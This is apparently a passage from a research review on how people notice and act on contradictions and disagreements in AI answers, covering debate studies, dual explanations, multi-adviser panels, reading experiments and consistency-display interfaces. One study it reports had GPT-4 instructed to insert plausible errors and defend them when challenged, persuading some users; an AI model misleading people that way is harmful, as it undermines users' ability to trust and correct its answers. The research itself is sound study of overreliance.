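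In another 26.9 percent of cases, participants relied on both sides supporting the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes conceded the point or even stated the opposite of what the prompt had requested, and its failure to argue for one side gave readers a useful clue.

Contradictions within a single explanation also helped some readers. Among participants who saw only an ordinary explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7 percent). One explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding that some readers use such contradictions, although participants still judged only 35 percent of claims correctly when the explanation was wrong.

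Arguments for both sides did not help participants significantly more than the Wikipedia passages alone, whether the ordinary explanation was right or wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that reading the passages was more reliable than reading the model's explanations, but it took longer, at about two and a half minutes per claim compared with about one minute for an ordinary explanation.

### Reasons for and against an answer

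A later experiment kept the model's answer on the screen and added reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Each participant judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but probably could not solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

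The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 produced the answers. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The remaining groups saw the answer with an explanation by DeepSeek V3, either a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct or a dual explanation with reasons on both sides. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

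| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Participants accepted 57.3 percent of all answers when they saw a dual explanation, the same share as when they saw the answer alone, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Compared with a one-sided explanation, the dual explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 11 percentage points and of right answers by about 6.

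These differences are uncertain, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for them. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point reduction runs from about 25 points lower to 3 points higher. The gain in correct judgements over the answer alone was 6.6 points, with an interval from about 3 points worse to 17 points better. Both intervals may be too narrow, because each participant made eight judgements.

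In the paper's figures, the dual explanation, the reasoning summary and the full trace all led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone, though the full trace lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The paper says that only the dual explanation did both. Every type of explanation had a lower rate of false trust than the answer alone. The dual explanation had the lowest rate, by one point, but the full trace led to as many correct judgements.

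Results also varied with how well participants thought they knew the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, 64.0 percent of judgements were correct with a dual explanation and 47.4 percent with the answer alone. Among those who believed they already knew the solution, 61.5 percent were correct with a dual explanation and 80.0 percent with the answer alone, so reasons against an answer may have made people less sure even when they could have checked it themselves. Participants who could not solve the problem did slightly better with the full trace than with the dual explanation. Some of these groups contain few judgements because the 25 participants were split into three levels of familiarity.

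Some of the dual explanations did not logically contradict each other. In the paper's example, the answer to an integral is right, and the reasons against it are mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. The answer can be correct even if a careless calculation would have produced a different one. The experiment therefore tests the effect of counterarguments more than that of contradictions. A list of possible mistakes gives little reason to reject an answer unless the reader can check whether the model made one.

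Half of the answers were wrong by design, which favours any format that makes people more critical. The dual explanation would lead to more correct judgements than the one-sided version only if the model were right less than about 64 percent of the time. The same calculation gave a threshold of 60 percent for the study of claims, though both figures rest on small samples. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the dual explanation might lead to fewer correct judgements, because users would reject more of the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

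### Newer models and formats

Lee et al. and Si et al. generated their materials with versions of GPT-3.5 in the summer and early autumn of 2023. The choice of model probably has little effect on how people choose between two short passages, but it does affect the clues in the text, because a model that follows instructions better should concede less often when prompted to defend a false claim.

Later experiments let the opposing sides respond to each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts on a factual claim, and human judges could question either one. Other judges heard from a single copy arguing for an assigned verdict, which could be wrong. The paper concludes in favour of debate. Unlike readers of two fixed arguments, judges who can ask questions can test a suspicious figure, such as Joe Torre's ranking.

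*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reaches a favourable conclusion about human judges. Under its prompt, each debater has three rounds and may not concede or abandon its side. If the models comply, judges cannot rely on agreement between the two sides, as many participants did with GPT-3.5, and have to decide from the arguments alone.

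## Disagreement between separate AI advisers or components

Two AI systems can disagree without being instructed to argue opposite sides. Suppose one chatbot always dates a battle to 1643 and another always dates it to 1644. At least one is wrong, but neither has contradicted itself, so asking either one again would not expose the error. Conflicting samples from one model show that its probabilities are spread over several answers, whereas a disagreement between two systems need not mean that either is unstable.

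Components of one system can also disagree. One may rate a used car's price as reasonable because photographs show clean paintwork, while another, given only the car's mileage and age, may rate the same price as too high. At most one rating can be right, but each may be the best conclusion from the evidence that component had.

### Used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from seeing the output of each component of an AI system. In the study, 240 adults in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications, the asking price and an overall AI verdict. Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Half of the people in each condition also read explanations, which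 made four groups of 60.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced all the verdicts and explanations in advance, using separate requests for the photographs, the specifications, and both together. Participants could not ask the model questions.

Three car experts decided which prices were reasonable. Mishra and colleagues then chose 64 listings so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they did not. Participants therefore could not predict an error from whether the separate verdicts agreed. The table shows how often participants followed the overall verdict.

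| Separate verdicts | Overall verdict | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Wrong | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Disagree | Right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagree | Wrong | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Seeing that the separate verdicts agreed made participants more likely to follow the overall verdict. The increase was 9.2 percentage points when the overall verdict was right (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 14) and 12.5 points when it was wrong (about 4 to 21). These intervals assume that every judgement is independent. Differences between cars probably don't explain the effect, because all four groups saw listings drawn from the same set.

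Seeing a disagreement changed acceptance by less than one point. For wrong verdicts, however, the interval runs from about 9 points lower to 8 points higher, so a modest effect is still possible.

Mishra and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the separate verdicts would help most when they disagreed. Their main test, which counted correct decisions, found no significant difference between the two situations. The contrast in the table comes from a further analysis of how often participants followed the advice, which showed a clear difference (*p* < 0.001).

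Across all listings, showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent (*p* = 0.025). They increased acceptance of correct verdicts from 69.9 to 74.6 percent and did not significantly change acceptance of wrong ones. Participants who saw both features decided correctly 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for those who saw neither. Following every overall verdict would have led to correct decisions 75 percent of the time.

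### Did participants ignore a useful warning?

Mishra and colleagues describe the disagreement between the separate verdicts as "a potentially useful signal" that participants left unused, but this does not fit their design. The overall verdict was wrong on 25 percent of listings whether or not the separate verdicts disagreed. A participant who rejected the overall verdict at every disagreement would have been right on only a quarter of those listings. Ignoring the disagreement therefore did not reduce participants' accuracy, and treating it as a reason to reject the verdict would have.

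Participants rejected 46.5 percent of wrong verdicts when the separate verdicts disagreed and 31.2 percent when they agreed. This is the evidence that disagreement is a useful signal, but it doesn't show that wrong verdicts were more common after a disagreement. A smaller gap, 46.2 against 37.5 percent, appeared among participants who could not see the separate verdicts. They must have been reacting to something else, perhaps to cars whose prices were easier to judge. The comparison also rests on only sixteen listings with wrong verdicts, eight where the separate verdicts disagreed and eight where they agreed.

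Mishra and colleagues concede that their design can't show whether people would heed a disagreement that did predict errors. Participants also received no feedback on their decisions, so they couldn't learn whether the disagreement predicted errors.

The extra trust in agreement was unwarranted, because agreement was equally uninformative. The extra trust still raised correct decisions on those listings by 3.8 points, because the AI was more accurate than the participants and following it more often usually helped. If acceptance rose by the same amounts with a less accurate system, showing agreement would reduce correct decisions if the system's accuracy were below about 58 percent.

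### A second opinion

Earlier experiments on second opinions produced nearly the opposite pattern. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 online workers decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI classifier gave them a label for every review, and 15 of the labels were correct. Three of the four groups of workers also saw the judgement of another worker, who hadn't seen the classifier's label. These second opinions matched the classifier's labels about 77, 50 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the group.

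The table shows the chance that a participant in the group with 77 percent agreement followed the classifier. The percentages come from converting the coefficients of Lu and colleagues' statistical model, so they describe a typical participant and review.

| Classifier's verdict | No second opinion | Second opinion agrees | Second opinion disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| Wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

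A disagreement lowered acceptance by 20 points when the classifier was right and 24 points when it was wrong. Agreement did not raise acceptance. As one explanation, Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used the overall level of agreement to estimate the classifier's accuracy, then adjusted how much they relied on it in general.

Disagreement was only a weak sign that the classifier was wrong. Workers who agreed with the classifier 77 percent of the time disagreed with 40 percent of its wrong verdicts and 18 percent of its right ones. Since three quarters of its verdicts were right, the classifier was wrong in about 43 percent of these disagreements, so following it was still the better choice. When the workers who agreed only 30 percent of the time disagreed with the classifier, it was wrong in 26 percent of cases, barely above the 25 percent for all reviews. Yet the opinions of this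 second group reduced reliance on the classifier the most.

In the 77 percent group, overreliance fell by about 12 points and underreliance rose by about 6, but overall accuracy did not change significantly. At those rates, a second opinion would help only if the classifier were right less than about 66 percent of the time. This threshold is close to those for arguments on both sides of an answer.

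In a second experiment with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model, although it was drawn from the same set of workers' judgements as before. The label had no significant effect on overall reliance, overreliance, underreliance or accuracy. The results for single reviews were less clear than in the first experiment. When an opinion labelled as AI came from the high-agreement workers, reliance on right verdicts fell by about as much after an agreement as after a disagreement. The evidence that disagreement lowers reliance on both right and wrong advice therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, in which participants knew the second opinion came from a person.

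Lu and colleagues also let people choose whether to request a second opinion. In the high-agreement group, 31 people did so at least once. They accepted 47 percent of the classifier's wrong verdicts, compared with 61 percent among matched participants who had no such option, and they did not reject significantly more of its correct verdicts. But because they chose to ask, they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the matching did not account for.

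The way the advice appeared on the screen may explain why disagreement mattered in this study but not in the one about cars, though neither study tested this. Lu and colleagues' participants saw two opposing verdicts. The car buyers saw an overall verdict and two separate ones, so even when the separate verdicts disagreed, two of the three supported the same answer, which could have looked like a majority.

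### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants made each prediction before reading the advice and again afterward. The advisers were decision trees, programs that sort cases with a series of simple rules, and GPT-4o turned their reasons into prose. Each adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

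The table covers people with three advisers whose first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right answer, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to a right answer, panel split | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer, panel split | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Unanimous panels of AI advisers made people more likely to correct a mistake, but also more likely to abandon a right answer. Some participants treated the number of advisers who agreed as evidence. One explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

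This overreliance was more justified than the car buyers' trust in agreement. When all five advisers agreed, their prediction was highly accurate, so it made sense to follow them more often. But because unanimous advice was also more accurate, the experiment can't distinguish a sensible response to better advice from a habit of following any consensus. The study of car prices could distinguish them because it held accuracy constant.

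A single dissenting adviser changed people's behaviour on two of the tasks. With five advisers, people switched to the majority's prediction about reoffending 67 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38 percent when it split four to one, and 21 percent when it split three to two. On the income and dating tasks, final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but not significantly more accurate with five than with one. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of a significant gain with five partly to near-even splits, which left people unsure and did not improve their answers.

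### Checking a chatbot against other AI tools

None of these experiments let people consult a second chatbot. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) came closer in *The Decision to Verify*, where 199 people could check a chatbot's answers against any source they liked. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened.

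People who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, agreed with the chatbot more often when it was right (*p* = 0.019). The number of AI sources was not significantly related to agreement when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues interpret the first result as people agreeing more because another AI source confirmed the chatbot's answer.

That interpretation goes beyond the data, because the extension did not record what the other sources answered. In a further analysis, people who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate across all six questions, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more than their own average. The difference in accuracy may therefore come from the kind of person who checks other AI tools, rather than from the checking. But people may also have checked most on the hardest questions, which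 would hide a real benefit.

When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, the most common theme in their answers was whether several sources agreed.

### Why agreement between similar models is weaker evidence

One of the six questions asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognized themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many web pages credit Asian elephants, from a better-known study in 2006. Two chatbots that search the web can find the same pages and both answer "elephants". The second chatbot then repeats the first one's error and appears to confirm it. (Errors don't always coincide, as AI search summaries sometimes name magpies.)

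A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two models each get 75 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and let *w* be the share of questions on which both are wrong. Both are then right on a share of 0.5 + *w*, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.5 + w}{0.5 + 2w}$$

| Errors | Both wrong (*w*) | Models agree | Right when they agree |
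|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 62.5% | 90% |
| Partly shared | 15% | 80% | 81% |
| Identical | 25% | 100% | 75% |

Agreement between models raises the chance of a right answer from 75 to 90 percent if their errors are independent, but doesn't raise it if their errors are identical. For models trained on similar text, the increase is probably somewhere in between, because they can learn the same outdated facts.

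Different names or labels don't reliably show that AI advisers are independent. In the study of car prices, the two separate verdicts both came from GPT-5.1, so they could reflect the same mistaken assumptions about the market even if they looked like two sources. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, in which people gave extra weight to sources that agreed only because they shared an origin, although the instructions had told them to count only separate support. Models from different companies can also share errors, which may be why GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all differed from the answer key in the same way on one of Ding's questions.

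Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right, but they don't weaken disagreement as a warning. When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so each has a 50 percent chance of being right however much their errors overlap. For models with partly shared errors, disagreement lowers the chance that the first answer is right from 75 to 50 percent, while agreement raises it by only about 6 points. Disagreement is a weaker warning if the second model is less accurate. If the second model were right only 60 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the first model's answer would still have a 67 percent chance of being right after a disagreement.

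## How users notice and interpret contradictions

A contradiction in a chatbot's answer changes the user's decision only if the user reads both statements, keeps both in mind, notices that they conflict, takes the conflict as a sign of unreliability, and acts on it. The table shows how each step could fail for someone reading the reply about Brazil, in which the two population figures contradicted the "yes".

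| Step | How it could fail | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read both statements | The user copies the "yes" and skips the figures | Records of people working with a chatbot |
| Hold them in mind together | The user has forgotten the first figure by the time the second appears | Older reading experiments |
| Recognize the conflict | The user remembers both figures but never compares them | Older reading experiments, and Park and colleagues' study of AI reasoning |
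| Take it as a sign of unreliability | The user assumes that the figures come from different years | Both kinds of study |
| Act on it | The user doubts the answer but adopts it anyway | Records of people working with a chatbot |

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how readers notice contradictions by planting them in texts. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) tested children in the third to sixth grades. In some of the studies, Markman had the children repeat sentences to make sure they had both conflicting statements in mind, or warned them that there was a problem. Markman concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to store the information, draw any necessary inferences, bring the statements back to mind and compare them. The children could take these steps but did not do so on their own.

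### Contradictions planted in texts

Adults also miss contradictions, even when they are looking for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. An experimenter first pointed out two contradictions in a practice text, and the students were instructed to search for more, with no time limit. Half read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones.

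The researchers also varied the wording of the contradiction. In one text, the second-to-last sentence described "erratic changes" in public opinion. One version of the last sentence explained "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. Another gave a new argument, ending with the conclusion that opinions were stabilizing. The table shows how many students found the contradiction.

| | Last sentence refers back | Last sentence presents new information |
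|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 42 of 47 (89%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Three paragraphs | 30 of 47 (64%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of wording to how readers connect sentences. A phrase such as "this stability" makes a reader look back for something it could refer to, and the search exposes the conflict. Readers don't expect new information to match anything, so they add it without checking it against what they have read.

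The effect of length is more surprising, because the contradictory sentences were adjacent in every version. The researchers suggest that readers of a longer text have more ideas to connect the last sentence to, and that not all of them reveal the conflict. They found no sign that students with longer texts were more reluctant to report a contradiction. When the last two sentences were consistent, 19 percent of students with three paragraphs wrongly reported a contradiction, compared with 15 percent of those with one.

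Students who missed a contradiction rated their understanding of the text at 3 or 4 out of 4 in 45 of 66 cases. Glenberg and colleagues call this the illusion of knowing, and propose that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong. But students who found the contradiction also gave a 3 or 4 in 97 of 122 cases. The ratings may therefore reflect how clear the text seemed, rather than whether students thought it was consistent.

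Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, recorded what readers did when they reached a contradiction. They showed 90 students passages about world history on a computer, one sentence at a time, and let them go back to earlier sentences in the same paragraph. They created each contradiction by changing a single word. For example, one passage described all industries as privately owned, then described the textile industry as government-owned in the next sentence.

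Students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with earlier ones. When the second sentence of a paragraph contradicted the first, 31 percent immediately went back to check, compared with 7.5 percent when the two agreed. Afterward, the researchers showed them the paragraphs again and asked which sentence, if any, was inconsistent. About two thirds of the answers were right. Just under two thirds of the students who identified a contradiction said they had noticed it on first reading. This suggests that only about four in ten had noticed a given contradiction before being asked, though the estimate relies on students' memory.

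Baker and Anderson warned half of the students about inconsistencies in advance, but the warning made no difference to any of their measures. They suggest that all the students read carefully because the students expected questions. If so, a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may not help people who already read closely. The experiment did not test whether a warning would help someone in a hurry.

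Slower reading doesn't prove that a reader has noticed a conflict. Students who spent longer on the inconsistent sentences were no more likely to identify them later. *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories* (Zabrucky and Ratner, 1986) found that both third and sixth graders slowed down at inconsistencies, but the sixth graders were more likely to look back and to report them. People in Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment spent an extra 20 seconds on contradictory chatbot replies, but this is weak evidence that they had noticed the contradiction.

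### Distance and subject knowledge

Contradictions should be harder to notice when the statements are far apart, because the reader has to remember the first one or go back to it. Glenberg and colleagues describe an earlier, unpublished study with a 1,600-word text on visual perception. A passage near the end contradicted an unstated conclusion that followed from the earlier text. Although 95 percent of readers were confident that they understood the late passage, none said in interviews that they had spotted the contradiction. It is unclear how much of this was due to distance, because readers also had to work out the conclusion themselves.

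In a long chat, a user might learn that a museum closes on Mondays and, 20 messages later, receive an itinerary that includes a visit on 12 October. To notice the conflict, the user must both remember the closing day and know that 12 October is a Monday. They can scroll back, but have little reason to unless they already suspect a problem.

Some conflicts are visible only to someone who knows the subject. A reply might recommend ibuprofen and later advise against all nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs. A reader who doesn't know that ibuprofen is one of these drugs has no reason to compare the two sentences. Glenberg and colleagues suspect that people are worst at detecting their own lack of understanding in unfamiliar fields. If so, users who are unfamiliar with a subject are the least likely to notice contradictions, even though they have the greatest need for a warning.

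Readers can miss a contradiction even when they know the relevant facts. *Text validation* reports an experiment in which readers judged whether sentences were consistent with a text and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In another experiment, readers answered the same sentences rephrased as direct questions, and they were about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. This suggests that the first group had the information they needed but did not apply it.

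Readers who know a subject can also find errors by comparing a text with what they already know. Baker and Anderson asked a second group of 36 students to explain any inconsistencies they found. When a paragraph had no planted contradiction, students called it consistent in only 29 percent of their responses. Many objected to claims that conflicted with their own knowledge, such as a reference to serfs in Moslem society. Readers with this knowledge can catch a wrong answer even when it is internally consistent, while beginners have to rely much more on conflicts within the text.

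### What readers take a contradiction to mean

Someone who notices a conflict may explain it away. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch reported that many participants missed contradictions in short paragraphs. When these participants later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the conflicting statements or neither, or gave an explanation that reconciled them. Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results in a model of reading by assuming that such readers hold too strongly to their overall interpretation of a text or to their prior beliefs. A chatbot reply that opens with a verdict could encourage readers to do this, since it gives them an interpretation before they reach the evidence, but the experiment did not test that.

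Baker and Anderson report similar reactions from Baker's 1979 study. Students identified only 38 percent of the confusing passages, which had problems such as unclear pronouns, unsuitable linking words and inconsistent facts. Some had resolved a problem by making an inference, and others had decided it was too trivial to matter. Readers who don't report a conflict may therefore still have noticed something odd.

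Reconciling contradictory statements is often sensible when the author is a person. If a historian writes that a war began in 1914 and ended in 1818, the reader can safely assume the second date should be 1918. When a language model gives two conflicting figures, one may have no basis at all, and reconciling them can make an invented figure seem reasonable.

Readers can also make too much of a contradiction. According to an old legal maxim, a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything. This makes some sense if the witness is lying, because the motive for one lie may apply to the rest of the testimony, but less if the witness has misremembered a detail. Contradictions from a language model are usually more like faulty memory, since they can arise when the model has learned little about one fact.

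A calculation shows how far one error should lower confidence in other statements. Suppose that half of all witnesses get 5 percent of details wrong and the other half get 40 percent wrong. Before hearing any testimony, a juror should expect a detail to be wrong 22.5 percent of the time. If the juror then discovers one error, the chance that the witness belongs to the less reliable half rises from 50 to 89 percent:

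$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89$$

The chance that another detail is wrong rises to about 36 percent (0.89 × 40 percent + 0.11 × 5 percent). The juror should be more cautious, but each of the other details still has a nearly two-thirds chance of being right. If all witnesses had the same error rate and made their errors independently, finding one error would not change the chance that the other details are wrong.

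If a chatbot's error rate varies by subject, a contradiction about a village's history is a reason to doubt its other claims about the village, but a much weaker reason to doubt its explanation of photosynthesis. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment had less trust in a system to make similar judgements after reading a single piece of contradictory reasoning. It is unclear whether they overreacted, because the experiment did not establish how reliable the system's other judgements would have been.

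Advice, unlike testimony, can change for good reasons. A financial adviser who recommends a fixed-rate mortgage in March and a variable one in June may be responding to new interest rates. A client can ask what changed and judge the reason. A chatbot can also give a reason when asked, but it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its text, so the reason may not be what caused the change.

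### Doubting an answer and adopting it anyway

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agreement with the chatbot was 85.2 percent for consistent replies and 62.3 percent for inconsistent ones. The researchers did not measure how many readers noticed each contradiction. If those who missed it still agreed 85.2 percent of the time, the agreement rate among those who noticed it can be calculated from the share who noticed. The table uses the lowest, average and highest detection rates from Glenberg and colleagues' experiment.

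| Readers who noticed the contradiction | Agreement among those readers |
|---|---|
| 38% | about 25% |
| 65% | about 50% |
| 89% | about 60% |

If few readers noticed the contradictions, most of those who did rejected the answer, and the main problem was that the others missed them. If nearly all readers noticed, more than half adopted the answer anyway. The table can't show which case is closer to what happened, because the detection rates come from students who were searching for contradictions in very different texts.

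Some people question a chatbot and then accept its error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people use GPT-4 to rank survival items, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the model to include plausible errors, such as the claim that matches were vital on the moon, and to defend them if challenged. They recorded participants' clicks, scrolling and typing, used software to group similar sequences of actions, and examined how these groups related to the number of errors people had adopted.

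One group of nine people doing the ranking task showed high overreliance. They paused for a long time before typing and deleting text in the chat, and were often composing objections or follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant said they had discussed a disagreement with the model, "and it convinced me." Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that people sensed a problem but didn't check it effectively, possibly because of time pressure or the model's persuasiveness.

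These participants had noticed that the answer conflicted with their own knowledge, not that the model had contradicted itself. The model was also instructed to stand by its errors, so it was unlikely to change its answer when questioned. The results show how people can abandon a justified doubt when a model is consistently wrong, but the same people might have responded differently if it had changed its answer.

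The recordings also suggest that some users never read the text closely enough to find a contradiction. In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. These are correlations from tasks with a 15-minute limit, and the researchers inferred people's thinking from their actions and brief comments afterward. Someone who copied a paragraph quickly may still have read it carefully first.

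### Questioning answers in everyday use

Chat records show how often people question answers outside assigned tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* analyses 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Users had shared the conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. A language model labelled each message as accepting, checking or challenging the answer, or as not responding to a checkable claim. Checking includes asking "Are you sure?" or requesting a source, while challenging means disputing the answer or offering a different one. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels.

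Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 percent of the messages that responded to a checkable claim. These made up about 22 percent of all the messages. The share of all answers that users questioned must be lower, because the analysis leaves out answers that received no reply. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, users visibly questioned about 18 percent of answers. They may have checked others elsewhere, which a chat record would not show.

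Most of this questioning came from a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five messages that responded to checkable claims, the most sceptical tenth had a questioning rate of about 71 percent or more. This tenth included 14.0 percent of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2 percent of those that began with a writing task. This may be because users can often test technical advice by trying it.

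Users were more likely to question answers with certain features, but most of the effects were small. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that a user would check it rather than accept it were about 10 percent higher. After a refusal, the odds of checking were 83 percent higher, and the odds of challenging roughly doubled. Overall, the wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user did next. The researchers did not look for contradictions, so their results can't show whether users question contradictory answers more than consistent ones.

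People's own accounts suggest that they check more often. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 38 percent said they always verified the output, 51 percent did so selectively and 11 percent never did. These figures include checking outside the chat. They may overstate how much people verify, because some participants who claimed to verify everything also said that they relied on the chatbot's summaries without question.

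A few survey answers show how inconsistency might affect these decisions. Asked how they had recognized false output, one participant wrote, "Answers were inconsistent or simply wrong." Another wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Someone with this habit will not be prompted to check an answer by a contradiction they don't notice. Ryser and colleagues did not count how many people used inconsistency as a sign of error.

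Neither study measured how often people ask the same question again, which is the simplest way to discover that a chatbot's answers conflict. The labels in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* have no category for repeated questions, and a question repeated in a new chat would appear in the data as a separate conversation. The missing rate matters because it affects how often users see a conflict. In the earlier calculation with three options, two runs at a temperature of 0.5 gave different answers 23.5 percent of the time. If users repeated one question in 20, they would see a conflict on about 1 percent of their questions. Those who repeat a question may also be the ones who already doubt the answer, in which case the users who trust it most would seldom see a conflict.

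## Displaying inconsistency to users, and removing it

An interface can put a user's question to a model several times and show how the answers vary. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes, and the model generates ten answers, seven of which give 5 p.m. The interface could show all ten, or it could show one and either underline "5 p.m." because other answers contradict it or note that seven of the ten agree. Software can also flag contradictions within a single answer, such as one that gives 5 p.m. at the top and 6 p.m. further down. That check needs no extra answers, but it can't find disagreements between answers.

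### From samples to marked claims

In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) built a system that marks individual claims. They first watched five people check facts in OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. Participants drew up to five samples per question and found them hard to compare. One said they would read only three random samples even if they had ten. Four participants also looked at token probabilities, but agreed that these were not enough to judge a statement. A token can have a low probability just because the model could have written "football player" instead of "footballer".

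RELIC therefore compares meanings:

1. The software sends the user's prompt to the model repeatedly, which produced 20 samples in the paper's example.
2. A language model splits the top response into single facts, such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish".
3. It turns each fact into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
4. A question-answering program looks for the answer in every sample.
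5. Another program groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and labels each group by whether it supports the original claim, contradicts it or does neither.

The interface prints the top response with a small bar above each key word. Blue shows the share of samples that support the word, orange shows the share that contradict it, and blank space shows the share that don't mention the fact. Clicking a word lists the alternatives and the number of samples that support each. Users can also edit the text and get new bars.

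Ten people used RELIC to correct a generated biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. On seven-point scales, they rated the system's ease of use at 5.7 on average and their confidence while using it at 4.6. All ten said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times and compare the responses. They disagreed about how to treat details that most samples left out. Some removed them, while another participant kept them unless a sample contradicted them. The study had no comparison group, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how accurate the corrected biographies were, so it shows that people could use the display but not that they made fewer mistakes with it.

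One session shows how the bars can mislead. Most samples gave Featherstone's birthplace as Leominster, Massachusetts, where the flamingo factory stood. He was born in Worcester, which appeared as his birthplace in only one sample. The participant noticed that Worcester was also in the name of a school, became suspicious and shortened the claim to "born in Massachusetts", which is true. Another participant changed the year when Featherstone supposedly entered an inventors' hall of fame from 2007 to "2000s", but a vaguer date can make that claim true only if he did enter it.

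### Showing ten answers at once

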